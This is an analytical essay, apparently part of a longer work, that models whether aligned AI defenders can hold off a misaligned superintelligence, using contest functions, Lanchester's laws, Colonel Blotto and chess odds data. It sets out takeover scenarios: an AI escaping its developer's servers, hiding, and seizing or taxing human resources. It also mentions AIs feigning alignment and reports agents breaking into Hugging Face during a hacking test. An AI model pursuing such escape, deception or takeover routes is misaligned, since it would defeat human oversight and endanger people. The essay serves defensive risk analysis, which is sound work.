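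Christiano replied that he had a broader kind of deference in mind. A user could ask for flexible influence that stays under the user's control, and the AI would work out which resources were worth having, using all the knowledge available to misaligned AIs. The user has to approve the aim but doesn't have to think of the strategy. This answers Wei Dai only if users are willing to accept plans they can't understand. If they insist on understanding every move, the defender can use only strategies that humans can understand, no matter how capable it is.

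Wei Dai also questions gathering influence now and deciding later what to do with it, since some of the most consequential decisions may have to be made sooner.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, accepts that if humans had solved alignment, controlled 99% of the resources and weren't fighting each other, they would probably keep at least that share. But he wonders how they would get into that position, because in the scenarios that usually worry him, people deploy AIs without having solved alignment, and those misaligned AIs end up with most of the resources. He can imagine the 99% case if AI develops gradually, people have mostly solved alignment, and someone then builds a misaligned AI by accident or out of malice. The strategy-stealing argument is therefore most useful when a misaligned AI arrives late in a world full of aligned ones.

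### Capable defenders that still fail

Even a defender as capable as the attacker might not be able to hold it off. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-intentioned AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones. Destruction may be easier than protection. People may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack the resources they need. They may also have to prevent bad AGIs from being created, which is harder than fighting them off.

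Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme. People could forcibly prevent the creation of all AGIs, rely on friendly AGIs they cannot correct, or build a massive defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these.

The lack of trust would be reasonable, because if the symmetry thesis is right, an adequate defender could itself cause a catastrophe. People who let it act freely would have created a second attacker if they were wrong about its goals.

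The law would restrict the defender too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has suggested that good AI will stop bad AI, but otto.barten and Martin reply that the good AI might not have permission to do so. They add that if it broke the law anyway, the public might turn against it.

Limits on a defender's freedom to act can matter as much as a lag in ability. Suppose a defender is as capable as its attacker, but its owners take six hours to approve each action. It can act four times a day, while an attacker that needs no approval might act every few minutes.

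However, people choose many of these limits and could change them in advance. Security software already blocks malicious traffic without waiting for human approval. A law that let a defender disable hacked servers immediately would go further, but it would fall far short of creating an AGI that nobody can correct. Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger against defenders whose limits haven't been loosened in advance than against defenders in general.

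### The alignment tax in practice

The alignment tax can put a defender behind before any contest begins. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some training time for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

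Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

If time horizons double every four months, a rival that kept going would gain about 8% in time horizon relative to a company that halted completely for two weeks, and about 27% relative to one that halted for six. The summer pauses were only partial, so they probably caused less of a lag than complete halts of the same length would have. These lags are small compared with the six months that Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about, although a pause with no fixed end could cause a far longer one.

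A pause also puts a developer behind only those who don't pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work over the same summer, so neither necessarily fell far behind the other, but both would have fallen behind a misaligned AI that was improving itself at the time.

With several defenders, the one that cares most about people might contribute most of the resources for defence. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a situation in which whatever one AI gives to humans also benefits every other AI that cares about them, so each prefers that another AI gives. In equilibrium, an AI gives something only if all the AIs that care more have already given everything they have. If contributions to defence work the same way, the defender that cares most about people will also have the least left to improve itself.

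### Outnumbering a misaligned superintelligence

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea. It has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, and might well have ruled the world if it had been transported 200 years into the past, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak's argument has roughly four premises:

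1. Many actors have superintelligence. (He accepts that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed.)
2. To a first approximation, we can measure intelligence by computing power, so a side with more computing power has more intelligence.
3. Defenders have much more of it than attackers, just as the world now spends more on policing and defence than criminals and terrorists spend on attacks.
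4. Intelligence helps both sides, and any advantage it gives to attackers is finite.

He concludes that the present balance can continue. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately hard to carry out, and aligned superintelligences to discover dangerous technologies first, which would leave time to prepare.

In the discussion of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak says that the defenders' total power must completely dominate the attacker's, as the United States dominates North Korea. He says that a balance like the one between the United States and Russia would not be enough. But no single defender has to be as capable as the attacker, provided that many weaker systems can add up to a stronger one.

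Several commenters doubted that power would be distributed this way. One expected a few projects to control most of the powerful AI. Another argued that the AIs would be much more alike than people are, so if one turned out misaligned, the rest would probably be misaligned for the same reason. This is a serious problem for Barak, because he needs a majority of aligned AIs that don't all fail together.

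One commenter also argued that the most powerful AIs at any given time would be misaligned, because companies that took care over alignment would move somewhat more slowly. Barak replied that alignment makes AI more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in it. But others pointed out that an AI pretending to be aligned could seem just as useful until it was too late.

Even if most AIs are aligned, with a large enough gap in ability, more computing power would no longer reliably mean more intelligence. In Barak's own example, if North Korea were moved to 1825, it would have a small share of the world's people and money, but it might still win because of what it knew how to build. Carlsmith says that a power-seeking AI's success depends on both its absolute capability and the opposition it meets. He expects such an AI to face much better defences than existed in 2021, perhaps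 including specialised AIs that don't pursue goals of their own. That supports Barak's optimism only if the defences are good enough for the attacker's level of ability.

Judging by Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, computing power is already an unreliable guide to ability. If a misaligned superintelligence found a way to get much more out of each computer and kept it to itself, counting computers would greatly overstate the defenders' relative strength.

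The defenders' task might also be too large even for a big majority. One of Barak's commenters notes that humanity could not have stopped an asteroid in 1825, even though stopping one takes only a finite amount of effort. A misaligned superintelligence could try several dangerous technologies, and people would have to survive them all. If they had an independent 90% chance of surviving each of ten technologies, their chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%.

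The most concrete disagreement was about mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. A commenter guessed that 50 biologists trying to cause as much damage as possible could build them, given ten years and substantial funding. Barak thought 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against those 50. The commenter replied that even 5,000 might not keep deaths below 30%, partly because most large plants could die, so defenders might need to outnumber attackers by well over 100 to 1. These are guesses, and Barak said he was no expert in biology and wasn't sure intelligence was the bottleneck for either side.

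Barak and a commenter also disagreed about how quickly an attack gets harder as it gets larger. Barak suggested that killing 99% of people might be ten times as hard as killing 90%, whereas the commenter thought twice as hard was more likely. The commenter added that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to win. If it began with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of its adversaries, it would have about twice the resources of all the survivors combined.

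If defence takes 100 times as much intelligence as attack, and the attacker gets ten times as much intelligence out of each computer, the defenders need 1,000 times as many computers as the attacker. They could easily have that many if the attacker is hiding on a few stolen servers, but not if it controls a large company's data centres.

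## Mathematical models of a contest between unequal sides

How safe a defender is with 1,000 times as many computers as the attacker depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that converts the two sides' strengths into each side's probability of winning. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys the versions that economists use for lobbying, patent races, lawsuits, sport and war. Nobody designed these formulas to model a superintelligence, but they show which assumptions allow a defender to be behind and still hold off the attacker.

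### When the ratio of strengths matters

In the most common formula, only the ratio between the two strengths matters. If the defender's strength is d and the attacker's is a, the defender's chance of winning is:

p = d^m / (d^m + a^m)

Economists call this the ratio form, or the Tullock form after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study how interest groups compete for political favours. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. When m is close to zero, both sides have a nearly equal chance of winning however unequal they are, but when m is very large, even a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

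| Attacker's strength relative to defender's | Defender wins, m = 1 | Defender wins, m = 2 | Defender wins, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 17 |
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 257 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 10,001 |

A decisiveness of 1 could arise if both sides are searching for the best idea and every attempt is equally promising. If the defender makes 100 attempts and the attacker makes 200, the defender has a one in three chance of finding the best idea. Jia and colleagues describe a similar result for firms competing to invent a product. But the argument fails if the attacker's attempts are better as well as more numerous, as we would expect of a superintelligence.

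The formula treats the sides alike, but real defenders often have an advantage of position. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) allows for this by giving each side a weight. If the defender's term d^m counts three times as much as the attacker's, a defender with half the attacker's strength wins 60% of contests when m is 1, 43% when m is 2 and 16% when m is 4. So as contests become more decisive (higher m), a weaker defender with this advantage goes from favourite to clear underdog.

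We can now calculate a tolerable lag. Suppose that a side's strength is its skill multiplied by its resources, that skill doubles every T months, and that the defender has R times the attacker's resources. For a bar of b, the tolerable lag is:

L\* = T × [log₂ R + (1/m) × log₂((1 − b)/b)]

If T is four months and both sides have equal resources, then with a bar of 20% the defender can be up to eight months behind when m is 1, four months when m is 2 and two months when m is 4. With a bar of 50%, it can't be behind at all, whatever the value of m. With a bar of 99%, it has to be 27 months ahead when m is 1 and seven months ahead when m is 4.

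Greater decisiveness therefore hurts a defender that is the underdog and helps one that is the favourite. People would presumably want a very high chance of survival, which requires a defender that is stronger overall, with resources making up for any lack of skill, and a contest decided more by strength than by luck.

All of this assumes that somebody wins. Jia and colleagues also give a version with draws, which adds a constant s to the bottom of the fraction:

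p = d^m / (s + d^m + a^m)

Suppose m is 1, the defender's strength is 1, the attacker's is 2 and s is 3. The defender wins one time in six, the attacker wins one time in three, and half of all contests are drawn. If a draw counts as survival, the defender survives 67% of the time, compared with 33% if s were 0 and draws were impossible. But if both sides become ten times as strong while s stays the same, the defender survives only 39% of the time. If s represents natural obstacles, such as distance or the time it takes to build factories, they will protect people less as both sides improve.

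### When the difference matters

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that the outcome might depend on the difference between the two strengths instead:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(a − d)))

This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve, and k represents decisiveness. The two forms can give similar results for one contest and very different results for another.

| Defender's strength | Attacker's strength | Defender wins, ratio form (m = 1) | Defender wins, difference form (k = 0.01) |
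|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 33% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 48% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 0.005% |

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit fighting on a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts where the losers have refuges, information is poor, and the victors get tired or distracted. A conflict with a misaligned AI might well involve refuges and poor information, but software doesn't get tired.

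The forms also differ in where a small increase in strength helps most. In the difference form, it helps most when the sides are equally strong, which Hirshleifer considered true to military experience. In the ratio form with m = 2, it helps most when the defender has about 58% of the attacker's strength. When m is 1 or less, each extra unit of strength helps less than the one before.

In the ratio form, a side with no strength always loses to an opponent that has any, but in the difference form it keeps some chance of winning, so giving up can be rational. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize more spends about 66 on fighting, and the other spends nothing and keeps about a 7% chance of winning. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that a contest of this type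 can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war.

Hirshleifer interprets the 7% as either a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. Surrender might be bearable if it is a share, but if it is humanity's chance of survival, people should fight on even through enormous losses.

### Elo and the choice of scale

The Elo formula is the difference form applied to ratings, with k equal to about 0.0058. If we define a player's strength as 10^(rating/400), the formula becomes d/(d + a), which is the ratio form with a decisiveness of 1. A 400-point gap in ratings is then a tenfold ratio of strength. Jia and colleagues point out that the two forms are equivalent in general, because taking logarithms turns ratios into differences.

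We can't say whether ratios or differences matter until we decide what to measure. Suppose we measure computing power, and the ratio form holds with decisiveness m. Each doubling of computing power is then worth about 120 × m rating points. If a doubling added 60 points, m would be 0.5, and a defender with half the attacker's computing power would win 41% of the time.

The choice of scale also determines whether a fixed lag stays equally dangerous as both sides improve. Suppose the defender is always four months behind, and some ability, such as the number of software flaws a side can find in a day, doubles every four months. The attacker then always has twice the defender's ability. If the outcome depends on the ratio between them, the defender's chances never change. If it depends on the difference, a lag that was survivable at the start soon becomes hopeless, because the difference also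 doubles every four months. For example, if the defender starts at 100 flaws a day and the attacker at 200, twenty months later they find 3,200 and 6,400, and the difference has grown from 100 to 3,200.

If both sides' ability instead grows by the same fixed amount each month, the difference between them stays constant while the ratio shrinks towards 1, so a defender whose chances depend on the ratio gets safer without catching up. Anyone who claims that "six months behind is fine" therefore needs to specify which ability matters, how it grows, and whether the outcome depends on the ratio or the difference.

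### Lanchester's laws

Neither form explains how a large number of weak fighters can beat a few strong ones. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester offered an explanation in 1916, with equations for how fast two armies destroy each other. Let D and A now be the number of fighters on each side, and let q_D and q_A be their quality, the rate at which one fighter can disable enemies.

In the first case, everyone can fire at any enemy. Each side then loses fighters at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's quality:

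- dD/dt = −q_A × A
- dA/dt = −q_D × D

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that q_D × D² − q_A × A² stays constant during the battle. The defender therefore wins if q_D × D² is larger than q_A × A². Under this result, called the square law, numbers matter far more than quality. A side whose fighters have one ninth of the enemy's quality needs only three times as many fighters to match the enemy.

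Now suppose the armies meet in a narrow pass, where only equal numbers can fight at once. The extra soldiers have to wait, so each side's losses depend only on the enemy's quality. Under this linear law, the defender wins if q_D × D is larger than q_A × A, so fighters with one ninth of the quality need nine times the numbers. The linear law suits hand-to-hand fighting that breaks up into duels. It also suits firing blindly into an area, because a larger army gives the enemy more targets. The square law suits aimed fire at long range, where a whole army can concentrate on the same targets.

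If quality doubled every four months, a defender with ten times the attacker's numbers could be almost 27 months behind under the square law, but 13 months behind under the linear law. For any given numerical advantage, the tolerable lag is twice as long under the square law as under the linear law.

However, a larger force gets the square law's advantage only if its members fight together. Suppose that 100 attackers face 400 defenders, each with one ninth of an attacker's quality. If all 400 defenders fight at once, they win and about 265 survive. But if the attackers can fight the defenders 200 at a time, they beat the first group with about 75 attackers left and the second with about 33 left. Under the linear law, splitting the defenders would make no difference, since they would need 900 fighters to match the attackers either way.

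If a thousand weak defender AIs can share information and all work on the same intrusion, Lanchester's square law is the better guide. If each guards its own company's network and can't see the others, a misaligned superintelligence could defeat them one at a time. This is only an analogy, because AI systems don't destroy each other at steady rates as soldiers do.

Lanchester's equations also leave out luck. Hirshleifer notes that the ratio form reduces to them when decisiveness is infinite. A defender is then certain to win just above the threshold and certain to lose just below it, so the tolerable lag is the same whatever probability of winning is required.

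### Dividing forces between several fields

A conflict with a misaligned superintelligence would probably involve several domains at once, and each side would have to decide how to divide its resources among them. The mathematician Émile Borel introduced a game about this kind of choice, now known as Colonel Blotto. As *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game (2017)* describes it, two players divide their forces among n battlefields, whoever sends more to a field wins it, and each player's payoff is the proportion of fields won.

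Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved the version where one side has a larger force. Suppose there are ten fields, the attacker has 100 units and the defender has 50. The attacker should send each field a random amount between 0 and 20, with an average of 10. If the defender sends x units to a field, it has an x/20 chance of winning there. Any units beyond 20 in one field are wasted. If the defender avoids that waste, it can expect to win 50/20, or 2.5, fields however it divides its 50 units.

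By abandoning half the fields at random, the defender can match the attacker's average force in the other half and win half of those, which guarantees it an average of 2.5 fields. In general, the weaker side wins a share of the fields equal to half the ratio of its force to its opponent's.

That formula works only if the weaker side has more than 2/n of the stronger side's force. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) corrected a misprint of this boundary. With ten fields, the weaker side needs more than a fifth of the stronger side's force. If it has less than a tenth, the stronger side can outnumber its entire force on every field at once, and the weaker side wins nothing.

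Colonel Blotto is encouraging if people can survive by holding only some of the fields. If there are more than ten fields and holding a tenth of them on average is enough, the defender needs only a fifth of the attacker's force. If force doubles every four months, the defender could then be about nine months behind. But the game is alarming if people have to hold every field, because even a much weaker attacker wins some. With 100 fields, an attacker with a tenth of the defender's force wins five on average.

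### Weakest-link defence

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Derek Clark and Kai Konrad, 2007) models a weakest-link defence, in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. In their model, a defender with enough fronts to hold can expect to gain nothing by fighting, even if it has the advantage on each one.

If the fronts are independent, a defender with a chance p of holding each of n fronts has a chance pⁿ of holding them all. If the two sides are equal on each of ten fronts, the defender holds all ten about once in a thousand contests. To have a 99% chance of holding all ten, it needs about a 99.9% chance on each. In the ratio form, the defender would then have to be about 1,000 times as strong as the attacker on every front if m is 1, 32 times if m is 2 and nearly six times if m is 4.

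These figures still overstate the defender's chances, because the attacker can concentrate its strength. Suppose the defender is twice as strong in total and m is 2. On a single front, it would win 80% of the time. If it spreads its strength evenly over ten fronts and the attacker puts everything into one, the defender has a fifth of the attacker's strength there and holds that front 4% of the time. Some defences don't have to be divided this way. For example, once a defender has found a fix for a flaw, it can send it to every computer.

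The same arithmetic can help the defender, since many attacks also have parts that must all succeed. An AI might have to escape its developer's servers, get money, build a laboratory and stay hidden throughout. If it needs to win ten independent contests in a row, the defender can stop it by winning any one of them.

| Attacker twice as strong in each contest | Defender survives, m = 1 | Defender survives, m = 2 | Defender survives, m = 4 |
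|---|---|---|---|
| One contest decides everything | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Attacker must win all ten | 98% | 89% | 45% |
| Attacker must win any one of ten | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

When the attacker is twice as strong as the defender, the defender's chance of survival depends more on the structure of the conflict than on decisiveness. Neither of the extreme structures is very realistic. An attacker could have several complete plans, each with many steps, and would need only one plan to work. The steps also may not be independent. If the same trick gets the attacker through all ten steps, they amount to a single contest, and the defender's chance of survival falls back towards the value in the first row of the table.

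### Repeated attacks

If the defender has a 99% chance of surviving each attack, its chance of surviving 100 independent attacks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 100, it needs about a 99.99% chance each time. In the ratio form, the defender must then be roughly 10,000 times as strong as the attacker if m is 1, 100 times if m is 2, or 10 times if m is 4.

If every attack has the same independent chance of defeating the defender, the defender's chance of survival approaches zero as the number of attacks grows. This may not rule out a lasting defence, for three reasons.

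The risks from successive attacks may be linked. If a defence has a 1% chance of having a fatal flaw and otherwise works against everything the attacker can try, people have a 99% chance of surviving any number of attacks.

The defender may also learn. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first attack and falls by a tenth after each one, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on. People then have about a 90% chance of surviving forever. The risk falls this way only if the defender improves faster than the attacker finds new methods, which is least plausible when the attacker is pulling ahead.

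A failed attack may expose the attacker. If each failure gives the defender a 20% chance of destroying the attacker, people have about a 95% chance of surviving, even with no limit on the number of attacks. A defender that can only repel attacks doesn't have this protection, so the ability to strike back could matter more over a long conflict than a slightly better defense.

### Models of superintelligence

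Three recent papers apply ideas like these to superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the difference form for a race between two states to build the first superintelligence. If both states follow the same safety policy, the frontrunner wins with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, and σ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. For a given lead, the frontrunner is almost certain to win when σ is very small, and its chance of winning falls toward 50% as σ grows. They set σ at 0.1 or 0.2 for illustration and did not estimate it from data. If the lead is 0.5, the laggard wins 8% of the time when σ is 0.2 and 0.7% when σ is 0.1.

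Their model also includes something like an alignment tax. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, to gain 0.15 in capability on a rival that pauses. When σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2, the laggard wins 12% of the time if both pause and 38% if only the laggard races. The cautious side can thus lose most of its advantage even if its rival gets no better at research.

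The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, aims to show that pausing can be in a state's own interest if it considers losing control bad enough. It doesn't model a fight between AI systems. The state that wins the race may itself create the attacker by losing control of the AI it has built.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks whether a misaligned superintelligence would want to destroy people. He assumes that it cares nothing for human welfare and wants resources such as zinc. He argues that even a vast difference in strength doesn't guarantee catastrophe. The worst outcome requires that people can't credibly punish the AI or flee to a rival AI, and that the AI is too impatient to care about future income.

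His reasoning is clearest for an AI that people can neither punish nor escape. It can seize everything now, which gives it S this year and only s in every later year because people no longer have a reason to produce much. Or it can tax people at a level that keeps them working, which gives it T every year. If the AI values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, taxation is at least as good when:

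δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the AI prefers taxation as long as δ is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but it might be impatient if it feared that people or rival AIs would soon shut it down.

A more serious problem is that s has to be smaller than T. If the AI could earn more than 30 a year from people's land and energy without the people themselves, it would prefer to seize everything, no matter how patient it was. Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage, because even an AI that was better at everything might leave mining to people and use its own computers for harder work. But the AI might be able to build mining robots that cost less than feeding the miners.

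Thompson's optimism also depends on what counts as catastrophe. In his conclusion, he accepts that the AI might enslave people and argues that a patient slave-owner would keep them productive. If people could never regain their freedom, their loss would be irrecoverable even though they survived.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, people and an AI bargain over resources, and what each side can demand depends on how it would fare if bargaining failed. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people or need anything from them. It will accept a deal that leaves people as well off as they were before AI only if the fraction of its output they can destroy is larger than the fraction of all resources they need. If people need 5% of all resources to be that well off and can destroy 10% of the AI's output, such a deal is possible.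 If the AI's output then grows tenfold but the amount people can destroy stays the same, they can destroy only 1% of it, and the deal is no longer possible.

The paper explicitly assumes that people's ability to hurt the AI would decline in this way, and that a more capable AI could do more harm to people if bargaining failed. An aligned defender could make the first assumption false. If the defender grew as fast as the attacker, the damage it could threaten might grow just as fast, which would keep the fraction at 10%.

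### The missing measurement

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of a conflict between AI systems. Even for ordinary wars, Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates it. The main battle dataset covers 1600 to 1989, and most of those battles lasted no more than a day. The economist Hwang reported no consensus on whether the ratio form or the difference form is more plausible. Hwang also took a formula that combines the two and tested it on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War.

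More data might not settle the question. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers rarely observe a side's true effort and have to use stand-ins such as troop numbers, which leave out morale and intelligence. How the contest is going can also affect how much effort a side makes. Basketball teams that are far ahead often rest their best players, so in one study Jia left out every game in which a team led by at least 20 points after three quarters.

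Another difficulty arises if one side wins every contest. A larger gap in strength then always fits the data better, so the best estimate is infinite. If researchers staged contests between a superintelligence and weaker defenders, and the superintelligence won them all, they would learn that the gap was big but not how much the defenders had to improve.

The uncertainty about decisiveness can change the answer completely. Suppose the defender has 100 times the attacker's resources, skill doubles every four months, and people want a 99% chance of survival. In the ratio form, the defender's position would have to be at least this good:

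| Decisiveness | One attack | 100 independent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | Level in skill | 27 months ahead |
| m = 2 | 13 months behind | Level in skill |
| m = 4 | 20 months behind | 13 months behind |

The table is based on the assumption that 100 times the resources makes the defender 100 times as strong. If a tenfold increase in resources only doubled its strength, a hundredfold increase would make it four times as strong. The tolerable lag would then fall from 20 months to just over one month, for m = 4 and a single attack.

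## Chess and Go as evidence on skill gaps

The decisiveness of a skill gap is much easier to measure in chess than in a conflict between AI systems, because chess programs have played millions of games against each other and against people. Chess players also have an old custom of giving odds, where the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. This offers an easy way to test whether extra resources can make up for a lack of skill. Go players do something similar with handicap stones, and a bad Go player has also beaten a superhuman one.

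### Even games

With equal pieces, a large enough gap in skill leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and the program Stockfish 14's at 3549. For that gap, the Elo formula gives titotal a chance of 1 in 1.3 million. The gap would be larger today, because Stockfish is now at version 19, which its developers rate up to 44 points above version 18.

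The 1 in 1.3 million figure can't be taken literally. If titotal lost a thousand games in a row, we could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of winning was below about 0.3%, which corresponds to a gap of at least 1,000 points. Telling a 2,400-point gap from a 2,000-point gap would take hundreds of thousands of games. Engines also get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, so the human and computer scales are only loosely connected.

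At such gaps, upsets probably come from causes that ratings don't measure. titotal thinks the real chance of an upset is much lower than the formula implies, and about equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. If someone describes a superintelligence as 2,000 rating points above its defenders, we can't use the formula to tell whether the defenders would win one contest in a thousand or one in a billion.

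### Draws as survival

A defender that only has to survive can settle for a draw, which is now the normal result between the best chess programs. Pohl, in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, had Stockfish 16 play 1,000 games from balanced openings against another program, Torch. Stockfish won 64, lost 20 and drew 916. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments, where players use engines to help them. Uski, in *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, played two recent versions of Stockfish against each other and got 98 draws in 100 games. With twice the thinking time, all 100 games were drawn.

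Those opponents were close in strength, so we can learn more about lag from games in which one side has less time to think. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reports experiments from 2021 in which engines played copies of themselves that had more time. The table shows results for the copy with less time, calculated from the reported scores and draw rates.

| Engine and the stronger copy's advantage | Rating gap | Weaker copy wins | Draws | Weaker copy avoids defeat |
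|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14, twice the time | 38 | 3% | 84% | 87% |
| Stockfish 14, eight times the time | 81 | 1% | 75% | 76% |
| Fruit 2.1 (a much weaker program), twice the time | 121 | 13% | 39% | 52% |

With an eighth of its opponent's time, Stockfish won about one game in eighty but avoided defeat in three games out of four. Its expected score of 39% doesn't by itself show that it rarely won and usually drew.

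The weaker copy can do this because chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so the stronger side can win only if the weaker side makes a mistake. The weaker side doesn't have to find the best move every time, because a small mistake usually leaves the position drawn. It can sometimes draw even after losing a piece, since a king and bishop can't checkmate a lone king. But to win, the weaker side needs the stronger one to make a big mistake, and a very good engine hardly ever does. So as both sides improve, the weaker side stops winning long before it stops drawing.

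A player with far fewer pieces can sometimes hold a draw by building what chess players call a fortress. The Spectator's *man and machine* describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela Chess Zero, one of Stockfish's main rivals, sacrificed its queen. Stockfish failed to detect that its remaining pieces had no way into Leela's position, and the game was a draw, although Stockfish won the match. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a simpler example, in which White has extra pieces that can't get through and Black survives by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White, though a human can see that it's a draw.

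A fortress in chess holds because the rules limit what the attacker can do. White's rooks can't jump over pawns, and White can't invent a piece that does. Outside chess, an attacker could bribe someone to carry a memory stick to a computer that has no network connection, even though that computer might look like a fortress to the people who built it.

Survival by drawing also depends on starting from a roughly level position. To get more decisive games, organisers often start engines from openings that favour White. When Pohl gave White an advantage of slightly less than a pawn, draws between Stockfish and Torch fell from about 92% to about 55%. Modern Times ran a 728-game tournament with openings of this kind (*COMPLETED*, 2025). Black won one game, lost 303 and drew the rest, so it still avoided defeat 58% of the time. The final of season 27 of TCEC, a leading championship for engines,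 also used specially chosen openings, and 47% of its games were drawn (My TCEC Experience, *Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025).

The openings also change the apparent gap in skill. Stockfish was 15 rating points better than Torch from one set of balanced openings and about 80 points better from the mildly unbalanced ones. Two AIs that look evenly matched in easy conditions could be much further apart when one of them is at a disadvantage. Even so, an engine that consistently loses matches can stay fairly close in score. Stockfish has won every final since season 18, but its opponents have usually taken 40 to 48 of the 100 points, according to figures quoted in the discussion of *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026).

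Stockfish's 76% chance of avoiding defeat with an eighth of its opponent's time also applies to only one game. Its chance of playing ten independent games without losing any would be about 6%.

### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal then played Stockfish 14 at full strength, but removed some of its pieces first. Chess players count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The last column estimates how strong a player would have to be to do as well with equal pieces.

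| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | About 90% | 3900 |
| Two bishops | 4 | About 50% | 3549 |
| One rook | About 50 | About 2% | 2750 |

titotal also tried a few games with an extra knight and lost them all.

The winning method was to avoid terrible mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had lost all their knights and bishops, the score was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. Exchanges also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. Under Lanchester's square law, equal losses likewise increase the larger army's relative advantage.

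The rook result is more surprising. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw and played about thirty more before winning one. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful only late in the game. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had lost most of the advantage by the time the rook came into play. Defenders could have the same problem with forces that are slow to deploy, such as an army that takes three months to mobilise.

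These samples are tiny. Nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and two wins in four with a rate from 7% to 93%, or more than 450 rating points in either direction. The queen games still show that a weak amateur can beat a program some 2,400 points stronger, given enough extra material.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish is not designed to play without a queen. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that such engines choose moves as if their opponent will reply perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, Stockfish would lose without its queen whatever it played, so it has little basis for choosing a confusing move over a simple exchange. A program that accounted for human mistakes would avoid the exchange and keep the position complicated.

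Volunteers have since built programs like that from Leela. According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the volunteers trained Leela's odds networks against other networks that imitate human players. In an early match, Leela played a grandmaster without one of its knights. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, links that match to a setting called contempt, which makes Leela play as if its opponent were weaker than itself.

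The new programs did far better than Stockfish had. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* says that a human now needs to be close to International Master level (about 2400) to break even in blitz, or fast chess, against Leela playing without a queen. titotal, with a rating of 1100, won nine games out of ten against Stockfish. Some of the difference comes from the speed of blitz, but even if slower play were worth 600 points to the human, the break-even rating would be about 1800.

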